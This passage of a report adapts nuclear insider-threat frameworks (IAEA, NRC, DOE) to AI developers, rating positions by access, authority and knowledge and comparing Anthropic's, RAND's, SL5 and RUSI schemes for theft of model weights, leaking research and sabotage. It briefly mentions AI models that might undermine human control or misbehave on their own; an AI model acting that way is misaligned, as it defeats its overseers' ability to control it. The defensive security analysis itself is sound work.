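# Classifying insiders at AI developers by access, authority and knowledge

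## Access, authority and knowledge in the IAEA's guidance

An insider is a person with authorized access to an organisation's premises, systems or sensitive information who could use that access to do harm or help someone else do so. Nearly everyone who works for an organisation is therefore an insider, though most never harm it. Security planners sort insiders into categories because a night guard and a finance director could do different kinds of damage, and a measure that stops the guard may not stop the director.

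Developers of advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also face threats from insiders. Their employees work every day with models and research findings that rival companies and foreign governments may want. Operators of nuclear sites have worked on this problem for longer. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body that advises states on nuclear security, describes insiders by their access, authority and knowledge. The same attributes can describe a position at an AI developer, meaning a job with its duties and permissions, as distinct from the person who holds it. For a position such as research scientist or chief executive, access is what the job lets its holder reach, authority is what it lets them order or approve, and knowledge is what they come to know through it.

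The nuclear record gives good reason to take insiders seriously. *Security Self-Assessment Toolkit for Nuclear Materials Facilities* (Noonan, Baweja and colleagues, 2021) repeats a finding by the scholars Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan that insiders carried out or assisted every documented theft of nuclear material. Yet Camp and Williams, two researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, note that few case studies of insiders at nuclear facilities are public, which makes causes and patterns hard to establish. Nuclear practice therefore offers a vocabulary for describing insiders, but no statistical evidence on whether access, authority or knowledge matters most.

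### The guide and its definitions

The IAEA's main text on insiders is *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, No. 8-G (Rev. 1) in its Nuclear Security Series, published in January 2020. It replaced a 2008 edition of the same title. Both editions cover the unauthorized removal of nuclear material and the sabotage of material or facilities. Both are non-binding implementing guides, which rank below the agency's "Fundamentals" and "Recommendations" and explain how a state might meet them.

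The vocabulary is in current use, though it may change. Camp and Williams quote the same three attributes from an IAEA circular, INFCIRC/908, in which nearly 30 countries pledged national measures against insiders. The Nuclear Security Training and Demonstration Centre's *International Training Course on Evaluation of Preventive and Protective Measures* (2026), scheduled for August 2026 in Seibersdorf, Austria, teaches "insider characterization" as part of its method. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nuclear security non-profit, reports that the IAEA has begun to revise its higher-ranking recommendations on physical protection, with insider threats among the priorities (NTI, 2026).

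The IAEA's 2020 guide defines an insider as an individual with authorized access to nuclear facilities, activities or sensitive information "who could commit, or facilitate the commission of" criminal or intentional unauthorized acts. The word "could" means that honest employees are included, whereas in 2008 the IAEA used "insider" only for an adversary with authorized access. The agency now uses "insider adversary" for someone who knowingly commits malicious acts. The newer usage suits a classification of positions because rating a job then implies no suspicion of the person who holds it. The definition also covers vendors, contractors, first responders and inspectors who occasionally enter a site or its systems.

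In the 2020 guide, access covers the areas, equipment and information that people need for their work. It includes physical entry, the handling of material, and on-site or remote computer access to networks that control processes, provide safety or hold sensitive information. The IAEA advises operators not to allow remote access to critical systems. At an AI developer, by contrast, almost everything worth stealing or damaging is on a computer, and staff routinely reach it over a network.

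In the IAEA's 2020 wording, authority includes carrying out operations as part of assigned duties and, for some insiders, directing other employees. A technician with no subordinates therefore has some authority, but would have had none under the narrower 2008 definition, a "power or right to enforce obedience". Authority is also a poor match for seniority, because several of the powers it covers belong to quite junior jobs. *Detection of Insider Acts in a Nuclear Facility* (2010), by Snell of Sandia, lists the power to authorize, prepare or verify transfers of nuclear material, issue badges, assess alarms, draw up access lists, maintain equipment or pass through a checkpoint without a search.

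The IAEA describes an insider's knowledge as ranging from limited to expert. It covers the facility, its activities and its systems, and may include the protection systems, operating procedures and how the site would respond to an incident. Snell's list adds how often events occur and which procedures people habitually violate. These are not recorded in any document, and a person learns them by being at the site.

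The three attributes overlap. The IAEA notes that they may include access to, or knowledge of, sensitive information, so being able to open a confidential document counts as access, and having read it counts as knowledge. A company can withdraw an insider's access to the document but not their knowledge of it. This difference matters most for research scientists, whose knowledge may itself be what is stolen.

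### An insider without all three attributes

According to the IAEA, an insider has at least one of access, authority and knowledge, but does not need all three to be capable of a malicious act. The agency's example is a manager at a headquarters away from the site, who may have limited physical access to the facility but could have the authority to issue a false order for a delivery to an outside location. Staff at the site who believed the order would use their own access to carry it out.

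In the 2008 edition, the IAEA placed this manager among people with "no access" to a facility and suggested that an assessment of outside threats could cover the case instead. In the 2020 edition, the manager has "limited physical access" and appears directly under the attributes of insiders. The revision puts people who are far from what is being protected in the same analysis as those who handle it. This is a useful precedent for AI developers, because an executive may never log in to the systems that hold a model but may still be able to instruct people who do.

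The IAEA also mentions that an adversary may feign authority or knowledge to start or ease a malicious act. A rating of a position cannot capture this, because it records what the position actually confers. The agency adds that insiders can choose the weakest target and the best moment, and can spread an act over a long period. A rating cannot capture this advantage either.

### Capability and willingness

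The 2020 guide also sorts insiders into categories, in addition to describing their attributes. An unwitting insider has no intent to do harm, but an adversary exploits them without their noticing, for instance through a link in a disguised email. A passive insider adversary only supplies information. An active, non-violent insider adversary uses stealth or deceit, and might accept that the act will be detected but probably not that they will be identified. An active, violent insider adversary is also willing to use physical force against staff.

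The attributes describe what a person could do. A technician with the same permissions could belong to any of the four categories, because the categories describe what an adversary is willing to do. Snell similarly separates motivation from opportunity, which consists of access, authority and knowledge, and treats an attempt as possible only when both are present.

The categories are useful chiefly for planning a response. The IAEA expects a non-violent insider to stop when challenged, and recommends treating a violent one like an attacker from outside. It also suggests using the categories to draw up a state's design basis threat, the official description of the adversaries, including insiders, that a site's protection must be able to defeat. But the categories classify people by their willingness, which changes with debt, resentment or blackmail. In Snell's scheme, analysts may assume that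 employees under an effective human reliability programme, with frequent checks and observation by co-workers, are not active adversaries. That assumption could be wrong about any given employee, and the job's permissions would be the same either way. A rating of positions therefore has to rest on access, authority and knowledge alone.

### A scale for positions

The 2020 guide contains no rating scale for insiders, either where it defines the attributes or where it covers evaluation. The IAEA does say that trustworthiness checks should follow "the level of access and authority", so that network administrators and people who work with nuclear material undergo more frequent and thorough checks than human resources staff. In an evaluation, evaluators first characterize insiders, then identify and rank targets, and then work through scenarios that pair a target with an insider. The guide uses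 numbers only for protective measures, where the likelihood of detection and the timeliness of a response are often measurable. Noonan and colleagues use a scale from "low" to "exemplary" to rate an organisation's programme against insiders, not the positions within the organisation.

The nearest precedent comes from nuclear transport. Lynch (2023), in *Vulnerable Position Identification*, describes a survey that a US government-sponsored team made in 2020. Experts considered 46 positions, from ship's captain to customs authority, and gave each a value between 0 and 10 for its access, authority and knowledge. The team then converted the values to green, yellow or red. For example, package operators, who prepare material for shipment, typically reach it without an escort. Their authority is limited. They may be able to delay loading but have little say over the movement or its security. Their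 knowledge is medium, since they understand the package and the schedule but not usually the protection strategy. Lynch stresses that the method evaluates positions, not individuals, and calls the colours a generalization from the experience of a largely American team. A reader who sees only "red" also cannot tell which attribute led to that rating.

A coarser scale that rates access, authority and knowledge separately is easier for outsiders to defend. Nobody could tell from public documents whether a job at an AI developer deserves a 6 or a 7 for access, but outsiders can often tell whether a second person or a technical control limits what the job's holder can do. A four-step scale is enough to record those limits.

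| Rating | Access | Authority | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: none | The position reaches nothing that the act requires | Its holder can neither perform nor approve any step | Its holder does not understand what the act involves |
| 1: little, so others must supply the rest | It reaches a minor part | Its holder performs or approves minor steps | Its holder knows fragments |
| 2: substantial, but a control or another person stands in the way | It reaches the target under a restriction | Its holder's decision needs a further approval | Its holder knows most of it, but rules withhold a part |
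| 3: no obstacle | It reaches the target freely | Its holder's decision suffices | Its holder knows all that the act requires |

No one appears to have published ratings of jobs at AI developers by access, authority and knowledge. All the ratings on this scale, for both nuclear and AI jobs, are judgements that neither the IAEA nor any AI developer has issued or endorsed.

Knowledge is the hardest of the three to rate. In *New Approach for Analyzing the Insider Threat*, another Sandia paper, Duggan and Scharmer hold that an analysis must assume that everyone with access also has enough knowledge to accomplish the task. They write that one cannot assume that the janitor does not know how to operate the reactor. The rule is prudent because people learn on the job and an employer rarely knows everything an employee has learned. Taken literally, though, it removes knowledge from the analysis,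 while the IAEA treats limits on knowledge as a preventive measure in their own right. Some harmful acts at an AI developer also take rare skill. A sensible middle course is to distrust a low rating for knowledge wherever access is high, and never to rely on an insider's ignorance as a target's only protection.

### Models, clusters and four harmful acts

A rating means little without a description of what the person might do, and describing that at an AI developer requires a few technical terms. The AI models these companies build are very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called model weights. Developers find these numbers in a training run. Software feeds the model large amounts of text or other data, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusts the weights slightly. It repeats these steps many times, often for weeks or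 months. Training takes place on a cluster, which is many thousands of specialised chips linked to act as one machine. Engineers save copies of the weights during the run in case a fault interrupts it. After training, the developer loads the finished weights onto a cluster to answer users' requests. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on suitable hardware without having paid for the training.

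Four acts cover most of what an insider could do with these things. Copying model weights is the closest to removing nuclear material, but the original stays in place, so a stocktake would not reveal the theft. An insider may also pass on algorithmic insights, which are the research methods and findings that let a developer train better models. These are held in code, documents and people's memories. They give the recipient the means to build a model, and perhaps the next one as well, instead of a finished copy.

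Corrupting a model or training run corresponds to sabotage. It includes spoiling a run so that the computing time is wasted, and altering a model so that it behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Misusing an internal model means using a model that the developer runs for its own staff for purposes the developer has not approved. Such a model may be more capable than any model sold to the public, or may lack the public version's restrictions. Such misuse has no good nuclear counterpart, because nothing leaves the site and nothing has to be damaged.

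Each position gets a separate set of ratings for each act, because its attributes can differ sharply from one act to another. A scientist who can read every research report in the company has full access for passing on insights, but may have no permissions on the files that hold the weights.

### Equal totals, different routes

A nuclear case with numbers, the removal of material from a storage vault, shows how to read the ratings. It compares the IAEA's example of a headquarters manager with an invented storeroom technician. The manager rarely visits the site, but the site acts on the manager's delivery orders without further approval. The technician enters the vault alone and handles the containers, but only carries out movements that others have ordered. Both know the routine well, but need-to-know rules withhold some information from them, chiefly how the site would notice a loss. The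 case also includes, for comparison, a shift supervisor who may enter the vault only with a colleague and may order a movement only with a second signature.

| Position | Access | Authority | Knowledge | Total | Route open to one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters manager | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | A false delivery order |
| Storeroom technician | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | Direct removal by hand |
| Shift supervisor | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | None |

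All three totals are 6, but they don't show that only the manager and the technician have a sufficient combination. A sufficient combination is a set of ratings on the three attributes that lets one person carry out a given harmful act without a willing accomplice. The manager can still rely on staff who fulfil the order in good faith, whom the IAEA calls unwitting insiders. The supervisor has no sufficient combination because a control limits every attribute.

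The same example can be expressed by writing each position's ratings as a triple (access, authority, knowledge). Two combinations are sufficient for the removal, (1, 3, 2) and (3, 1, 2), and a position can carry it out alone if it matches or exceeds either one on all three ratings. The supervisor's (2, 2, 2) is too low on authority for the first and too low on access for the second. Raising the supervisor's knowledge to 3 would bring the total to 7, higher than the manager's or the technician's, but the supervisor still could not carry out the removal alone. A ranking by totals would then put the supervisor first, and the most effort would go to the least dangerous of the three jobs.

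The two routes need different remedies. The IAEA's guide addresses the false order with document checks on shipments and a written procedure that fixes who may remove material from a vault, when, and how staff must authorize and record the removal. Two-party authorization, a rule that a sensitive action needs a second person's approval, would lower the manager's authority from 3 to 2. The guide addresses removal by hand with the two person rule, under which two qualified people keep each other and the material in view. This lowers the technician's access from 3 to 2. The IAEA adds that managers should rotate the pairs where possible, because long friendship leads to complacency. Neither remedy works against the other route, because a second signature on delivery orders does not stop a technician who acts without an order, and two honest people in the vault will load a shipment that both believe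 is genuine.

The IAEA's general aim is compartmentalization, which means dividing up areas, duties, time and information until no single person is likely to hold "sufficient access, authority or knowledge" for a malicious act. Sufficient combinations make it possible to check each position against that aim, but only for people acting alone. If a rating is 2 only because a colleague must give approval, and that colleague is a willing partner, the rating is in effect a 3. The IAEA concedes that collusion scenarios are difficult to construct because so many pairings of access, authority and knowledge are possible, and suggests that operators instead evaluate the measures that help prevent collusion.

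## How nuclear rules turn the attributes into lists of positions

Once an operator knows which positions would let someone do serious harm, it can restrict what those positions allow or more closely vet the people who hold them. The IAEA's 2020 guide recommends both. Operators should first look for signs of a motive, in applicants and again in employees. They should also reduce opportunities "by limiting access, authority and knowledge of insiders". The IAEA calls these measures preventive, and uses "protective" for measures that detect, delay or stop an act already under way, such as surveillance and locks.

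### Limiting each attribute

The IAEA recommends that operators limit access by letting staff enter only the areas their work requires, unless escorted, and enter critical areas only during their shifts. Operators should also record every entry and attempted entry to sensitive places and computer systems. To limit authority, they should separate duties and give each computer user only the privileges essential to the job, a principle called least privilege. An employee whose circumstances raise doubts might lose management responsibilities until a fresh assessment. To limit knowledge, operators should divide sensitive information into separately controlled pieces and log who opens it and when. They should apply especially strict controls to information about weaknesses in the site's protection.

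When someone leaves, the operator should cancel the person's access and authority and change the passwords. The IAEA suggests a non-disclosure agreement to cover the person's knowledge, which the operator cannot take back.

Several of these measures work less well on computers. The IAEA considers escorts, who can watch a visitor's hands in a vault, insufficient protection for computer systems. It also warns that barriers may not slow down an insider who already has credentials for the system, and that such an insider might remotely access physically separate systems at the same time. It therefore advises operators to emphasize prevention on computers and, even more, detection and response. This advice would apply almost everywhere at an AI developer.

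Under the IAEA's evaluation method, the state's authority usually sets criteria for how effective the measures must be, and the operator repeatedly tests and improves its measures until they meet those criteria. For preventive measures, evaluators check whether the procedures are adequate and whether employees follow them. For protective measures, they list each action an insider would need to take against a target, where it would happen, and which measures the insider would encounter there. Evaluators need not arrange these actions in a timeline, because an insider may carry them out in an unexpected order. A change in the threat, the measures or the site's operations calls for a new evaluation, so an AI developer that often reorganises its teams and computing systems would need frequent evaluations.

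### The NRC's list for power plants

The IAEA lets states and operators decide which positions need closer attention. In the United States, *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* (10 CFR 73.56 in the Code of Federal Regulations) lists such positions. The rule comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's civilian reactors. As of 16 July 2026, it requires a plant to vet anyone who will enter its protected areas without an escort. The plant must also vet anyone whose duties allow electronic actions, on site or remote, that could harm safety, security or emergency preparedness. The vetting covers identity, employment, credit, reputation and criminal record, and includes a psychological test.

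Paragraph (i) of the rule singles out five groups of job functions for closer checks. The NRC does not label the groups with the IAEA's attributes, so the last column below is an interpretation.

| Job function | Positions named | Qualifying attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive knowledge of the plant's defensive strategy | Security supervisors, security managers, training instructors, corporate security managers | Knowledge |
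| Power to grant others unescorted access | Site access authorization managers | Authority |
| Duty to search for weapons, explosives and other contraband | None | Authority |
| Access to, extensive knowledge of, or administrative control over plant computers and networks | Network administrators, IT staff who secure the networks | Any of the three |
| Armed security, alarm monitoring or plant operation | Armed officers, alarm station operators, reactor operators and others | Mainly access and authority |

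A position needs to match only one group to be on the list, and a single attribute is enough. The entry on computers joins access, knowledge and control with "or", so any one of them suffices. A corporate security manager who rarely visits the plant could therefore be listed for knowledge alone. A guard who searches bags is listed only because they can let a bag through. General managerial authority is not among the groups, so a plant's chief executive would be listed only if they also performed one of these functions.

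The NRC's test requires only one attribute, so it covers more people than a search for combinations of attributes that would let someone carry out a harmful act alone. A training instructor who knows the defensive strategy, for example, may be unable to use it without help but would be a valuable accomplice. The test includes such people without anyone having to work through every possible pair of conspirators. The drawback is that the plant also spends effort on people who could do little harm by themselves.

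The plant must repeat the criminal and credit checks on anyone in a listed position within three years, instead of the five allowed for other staff. It must also repeat that person's psychological assessment within five years. The first assessment must include an interview with a psychologist or psychiatrist, which other staff have only if their test results raise concerns. If the checks lapse, the plant must withdraw the person's unescorted access until it has completed them.

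The NRC selects people by their capability and then has the plant check their willingness to do harm. Passing these checks doesn't change a network administrator's permissions. A separate paragraph of the rules limits access by requiring each plant to keep a list of the people who may enter its vital areas unescorted, restricted to those with a continuing need. The manager who directs their work must reapprove the list at least every 31 days.

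### The Department of Energy's programme

The Department of Energy (DOE), whose responsibilities include nuclear weapons, has a stricter scheme for its own staff and contractors. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program*, or 10 CFR 712, as it stood on 10 July 2026, a position requires certification if it meets any one of these criteria:

- It gives access to Category I special nuclear material, broadly the quantities of plutonium or highly enriched uranium that need the strictest protection, or responsibility for transporting or protecting them.
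- It involves work with nuclear explosives, nuclear devices or selected components, or responsibility for protecting or transporting them.
- It gives access to information about weaknesses in the protection of such items during transport.
- It could otherwise significantly affect national security or cause unacceptable damage, and senior officials have approved its nomination.

Here too one attribute is enough, and it is usually access. The DOE defines access as proximity to the material or weapon, or control over the material. Knowledge counts by itself only in the criterion on transport, which considers the information a job lets a person see, not what the person has learned. An employer can check this from a record of permissions, without having to judge what someone knows. But someone who read the same information in a previous job would not be listed because of it. Authority has no criterion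 of its own, so a manager who could cause grave damage purely by giving orders would have to be added by nomination.

Before DOE officials nominate a position, they must analyse the risk it poses. If tighter controls would make the listing unnecessary, they must introduce those controls where practicable. This step is the most useful part of either rule for an AI developer, and the NRC's paragraph on repeat checks lacks it. If a developer found that 200 engineers could copy its model weights, under the DOE's approach it would first remove that permission from those who don't need it, then vet only those who keep it.

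A person who holds one of these positions needs a security clearance and must pass a supervisor's review, a medical assessment, a management evaluation and a security review every year. Holders also take random drug and alcohol tests at least once every 12 months, and some positions require a counterintelligence evaluation that may include a polygraph. Holders must report troubling behaviour in certified colleagues, as well as any condition of their own that requires medication or treatment. Officials must resolve any doubt about eligibility against the individual.

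Both rules may change. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal of 26 June, would make physical security requirements, including those for access authorization, less prescriptive and more performance-based. A performance-based rule sets the required result and leaves more of the method to the operator. If the NRC applied this approach to its list of job functions, plants would have more say over which positions receive closer checks. Comments were due by 27 July, but the NRC's *Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) extended the deadline.

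The Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program may get an expiry date. The department's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026) provides for many of its regulations to lapse one year after 13 July 2026 unless it extends them. The program would have five years, because the department considers it important for protecting staff, facilities, materials and information. The department said it would withdraw the measure if it received significant adverse comments by 29 June.

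### What would carry over to an AI developer

Lists of job titles would work badly at an AI developer. A reactor operator does much the same work at any plant, so a regulator can put the title in a rule. At an AI developer, a title such as "member of technical staff" can cover people with very different permissions, and a person may gain new permissions with each project. The NRC's descriptions of functions are more useful. "In a position to grant access" describes whoever approves requests for access to the weights, and "administrative control" over networks describes a cluster administrator, whatever the company calls the job. A developer could also adopt the monthly re-approval of access lists, and software could compare the approved list with actual permissions much more often than once a month.

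The nuclear lists also depend on a licensing authority. A plant's management cannot skip the checks, because its licence depends on a security plan that the NRC has approved. If one plant has denied a person access, another must complete the full initial vetting before admitting that person, even under escort. No US authority licenses AI developers in this way. A developer's management can write an equally strict list, but it can also shorten it, and a rival that hires a dismissed employee may never learn why the person left. The IAEA notes that national laws may limit background checks. A private company would also find it hard to justify annual medical assessments without a law to support them.

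The DOE can draw a clear line at Category I because the category depends on the type and quantity of nuclear material, which can be weighed. An AI developer could draw its line by how capable a model is, but it would have to judge that again for each model. Nuclear sites also keep precise accounts of what they hold and where, so a theft may show up as a shortfall. Similar accounts would not reveal that someone had copied a model's weights, because the original file stays in place.

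Even this would be difficult for algorithmic insights. The IAEA warns that an insider may take small amounts of less protected material until they add up to a quantity in a higher category. Researchers also gather insights a little at a time, but as a legitimate part of their work.

The most serious gap concerns knowledge. The NRC's criteria cover knowledge of a plant's defences and computer networks, and the DOE's cover information about weaknesses in transport protection, but neither agency lists a position simply because its holder knows how to make something valuable. Separate US rules on classified information deal with nuclear secrets of that kind. A developer that copied either list word for word could therefore leave out a research scientist who has no administrative permissions but could pass on insights worth more than a single model. The developer would need to add a criterion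 for knowledge of the research itself.

### RAND's comparison of compliance regimes

Someone also needs to make sure that companies follow a list of positions. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US research organisation RAND, draws on a study of seven US security compliance regimes in industries including nuclear, chemicals and health care, and on interviews with experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. It concludes that a working regime needs capable leadership, security requirements, a way to verify compliance and a means of enforcement. Where one of these was weak, compliance was less widespread and security gaps were more frequent. The report also recommends matching requirements to each organisation's risk and capacity, and consulting openly with those affected.

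By this standard, a list of positions is only a requirement. The NRC's rule adds a form of verification, because each plant must audit its whole access programme about every 24 months. It also adds a form of enforcement, because employees lose their access if their checks are overdue.

For AI, Mitch and colleagues set out four options and compared their likely effects.

| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
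|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards for developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Authorization for developers that sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with voluntary government help | Low | Low | Low |

The case studies support the general finding about what makes a regime work. The comparison of AI options is weaker evidence because it consists of the researchers' judgements about regimes that nobody has tried on AI developers. The researchers do not choose a best option. They think strict government-led rules may be warranted if advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, while a more moderate view of the risk may justify lighter arrangements.

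Mitch and colleagues list wider access to government personnel vetting among the areas for voluntary collaboration. This would help because a developer has no clearance system or counterintelligence service of its own to examine the people who hold sensitive access, although it can decide which positions deserve closer checks and remove permissions that nobody needs.

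## How AI developers and proposed standards sort insiders

No licensing authority gives AI developers a list of sensitive positions, so some companies and outside researchers have devised their own schemes. Most of these sort people mainly by access, especially access to model weights, and much less by authority or knowledge.

The schemes are easier to compare with an example. A hypothetical research manager leads twenty scientists, chooses their projects and reads all their results. She uses the company's newest internal model through an ordinary interface but cannot open its weight files or log in to the machines that process them. When one of her scientists needs that access, she approves the request, and a security officer must then approve it too.

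### Anthropic's basic and sophisticated insiders

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out the safeguards that the company applies as its models become more capable, grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Version 2.2 classifies insiders as "sophisticated" if they have or can request access to systems that process model weights, and "basic" if they neither have nor can request such access. The classification depends only on access, regardless of skill, so a brilliant scientist who has no login to those systems and no right to request one is a basic insider.

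The distinction affects which insiders the company claims it can stop. According to Anthropic, version 2.2, dated 14 May 2025, excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the scope of its ASL-3 Security Standard. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The earlier exclusion would not have covered an engineer with access to the weights who planned to sell them to a criminal gang, but the newer one does.

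In February 2026, Anthropic still did not claim that its ASL-3 protections would stop sophisticated insiders, who have the shortest route to the model weights. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) quotes the company's Risk Report of that month, in which Anthropic acknowledged that defending against such people "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". This does not mean that the company leaves them unmonitored.

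Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. It has a chapter on risk reports, including rules for external review, and puts its notes on AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in an appendix. Readers therefore need both the policy and the risk reports to learn which insiders Anthropic claims to stop.

Under the definitions in version 2.2, the research manager is a sophisticated insider if the company's access system allows her to request access for herself, and a basic insider if it does not. Her power to approve other people's requests does not affect her classification. The wording about requests is still the best part of the definition, because it covers people who have no access today but could have it tomorrow, whom a list of current logins would omit.

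The same term can also have different meanings. Delaney and colleagues count people who work with a foreign intelligence service as sophisticated insiders, whereas version 2.2 treats state-compromised insiders separately. Two security teams could therefore agree that they cannot stop sophisticated insiders but mean different people. There is also a dispute over whether a cloud provider's staff count as insiders.

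In a broader statement, which Delaney and colleagues quote, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards that are robust to malicious actors, "either internal or external". This commits OpenAI to considering insiders but does not distinguish executives from engineers. Delaney and colleagues also cite a passage from Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, but it concerns a model that might undermine human control, not a disloyal employee.

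### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues wrote their guide for developers that must report on the risks of using AI models internally. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require such reports but set no minimum standard for a company's safeguards. The guide proposes what a thorough report would contain. For insiders, a developer would present evidence on three factors:

- **Means:** whether the insider has the technical ability to cause the harm, including the ability to do it covertly.
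- **Motive:** whether the insider is inclined to cause harm.
- **Opportunity:** whether the insider could get the chance to cause harm undetected, given the access controls, monitoring and other safeguards.

The guide applies the same factors to AI models that misbehave on their own.

Its most practical request, under opportunity, is that a developer state its criteria for granting each type of access and give approximate numbers of employees and contractors at each tier. The suggested tiers are using the model, fine-tuning it (training it further on chosen examples) and accessing its weights. The count for weights would include people with access to the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. The developer would also count the people who can use versions with reduced safety filters, which red teams need to test a model for dangerous abilities. These figures would go to regulators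 in a confidential annex, because a malicious insider could learn from a detailed account of the defences.

Delaney and colleagues use "opportunity" differently from Snell, whose work on nuclear sites defines it as access, authority and knowledge. They put an insider's skills under means and include the chance of escaping detection under opportunity. They give authority no clear place, though their guide includes questions about operations that need several people's approval. Its headcounts cover those who can use a model or reach its weights, not those who decide who gets that access.

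The headcount would therefore include the research manager as a user of the internal model, along with perhaps thousands of colleagues. The guide also leaves out harm that insiders could do without internal models, such as the manager passing her team's research methods to a rival. That limit is reasonable for a guide to internal model use, but a developer could not use the headcounts as a complete classification of its staff.

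### RAND's security levels and the SL5 standard

Several proposals borrow their vocabulary from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which set out security levels for AI systems, with SL5 the highest. Each level describes how capable an attacker the system could withstand. An SL5 system could plausibly thwart the top-priority operations of the world's most capable state hackers. In a later report, RAND applies the same approach to algorithmic insights, with five levels matched to adversary capacities. It notes that insights are much harder to contain than weights, which a developer can keep in one place. Because these levels grade an organisation's protection rather than the danger from a particular job, a developer still has to decide which employees need the closest checks. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which proposes a national programme to reach SL5, lists personnel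 security among the key needs.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) proposes a way to make that decision. It is a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force whose contributors include security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic, although contributing does not imply endorsement. The draft is designed for an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It is not law, but is meant to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 if they choose to.

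The draft adapts a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One control, position risk designation, requires an organisation to assign a risk level to every position and screen the people who hold it accordingly. NIST's explanation refers to a federal system that assesses a position's duties and responsibilities to determine how much damage its holder could do through misconduct. The eCFR's *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements*, a federal rule, similarly sorts national security positions into three levels by the damage their holders could cause. An official who cannot log in to a sensitive system could still rank high under such a test because of the decisions they have the authority to make.

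Thiergart and colleagues propose classifying positions by access alone. A developer would give each position one of five sensitivity levels, based on its access to security-critical infrastructure and to "covered models", which are those that pass a capability threshold set by the developer. The levels run from SenL-1, for ordinary corporate access, to SenL-5, for custodians of the weights. The developer would review each position every year and whenever its duties or access changed significantly.

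The level determines how the company screens and restricts the person. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and people at SenL-4 and SenL-5 are also interviewed, along with their referees. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff at SenL-3 and above must report foreign contacts, those at SenL-4 and above must also give notice of travel, and those at SenL-5 also face restrictions after they leave the company. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting has limits and leave open whether SL5 is achievable without government help.

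The research manager would probably fall in the middle. She uses a covered model, so she has more than ordinary corporate access, but she has no custody of weights. Her exact level would depend on a separate framework document that defines the boundaries between levels.

The draft's rules for buildings make the manager harder to classify. Staff could reach the protected research network only from specially constructed rooms called Red Zones, and only people with SenL-5 clearance, the top level, could enter these rooms unescorted. If the manager's team worked on that network, she and her twenty scientists would each need either that clearance or an escort all day. Taken literally, the rules would put much of a research department at the level meant for weight custodians, and the five levels would then do little to distinguish staff from one another. The task force expects to revise the draft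 significantly, and it should include these rules in the revision.

One of the draft's controls limits the manager's authority, even though authority does not determine her level. Critical operations on weights need approval from two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian, so her own approval would never be enough. Her knowledge is less well covered. Thiergart and colleagues list AI research among the assets that need protection, but their summary of the sensitivity levels mentions only models and infrastructure.

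### RUSI's matrix for outside evaluators

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts a smaller group in finer detail. The paper, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, covers outside evaluators, whom developers engage to test models for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards. These evaluators are also insiders under the IAEA's definition because they have authorized access.

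Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. At the first, black-box access, an evaluator can only query the model and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information and may include fine-tuning, while white-box access includes the weights and training data. Their matrix then rates each type of access separately for each risk. A rating is high if the attack would be significantly harder without that access, medium if the access gives meaningful help, and low if it contributes only indirectly. These ratings are from the part of the matrix closest to theft and sabotage:

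| Type of access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Model manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Medium | Low | Not applicable |
| Reading model internals | High | Medium | Not applicable |
| Changing model internals | Medium | Not applicable | High |
| Training data | Not applicable | High | Medium |
| Evaluation data and results | Not applicable | Medium | Low |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium |

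"Capability reconstruction" means learning enough about how a developer trains its models to build a similar one, so it is close to stealing algorithmic insights. The matrix rates each risk separately, which shows differences that a single label such as "basic" would hide. For example, someone who can see only the training data cannot steal the model directly but may learn how to make another.

The ratings are expert opinion rather than measurements. Hurel and colleagues developed them by consulting 39 experts, partly through three online workshops, and describe them as indicative. Google, an AI developer, supported the project. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and few incidents are public.

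The matrix was not designed for employees, but it can be applied to the research manager. Her use of the model rates medium for theft. Her detailed view of how her team trains models resembles the access to training data and methods that rates high for reconstruction. The matrix omits her power to approve requests because an outside evaluator would not normally have it. A developer that used the matrix for its own staff would have to add authority to approve requests.

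### The same manager under each scheme

On the scale from 0 to 3 for access, authority and knowledge, the research manager might score (0, 2, 2) for copying weights. She has no access to the relevant systems, her approval needs a second signature, and she knows much but not all of how the company protects the files. For passing on her own team's insights, she might score (3, 2, 3). She can read everything the team produces and understands it fully, but she officially needs another manager's consent to share it outside the team. These ratings are judgements about an invented job.

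| Scheme | What decides the result | Result for the research manager |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's version 2.2 | Access that she has or can request | Basic, unless she may request access |
| Means, motive and opportunity | Type of access, in the headcounts | A user of the internal model |
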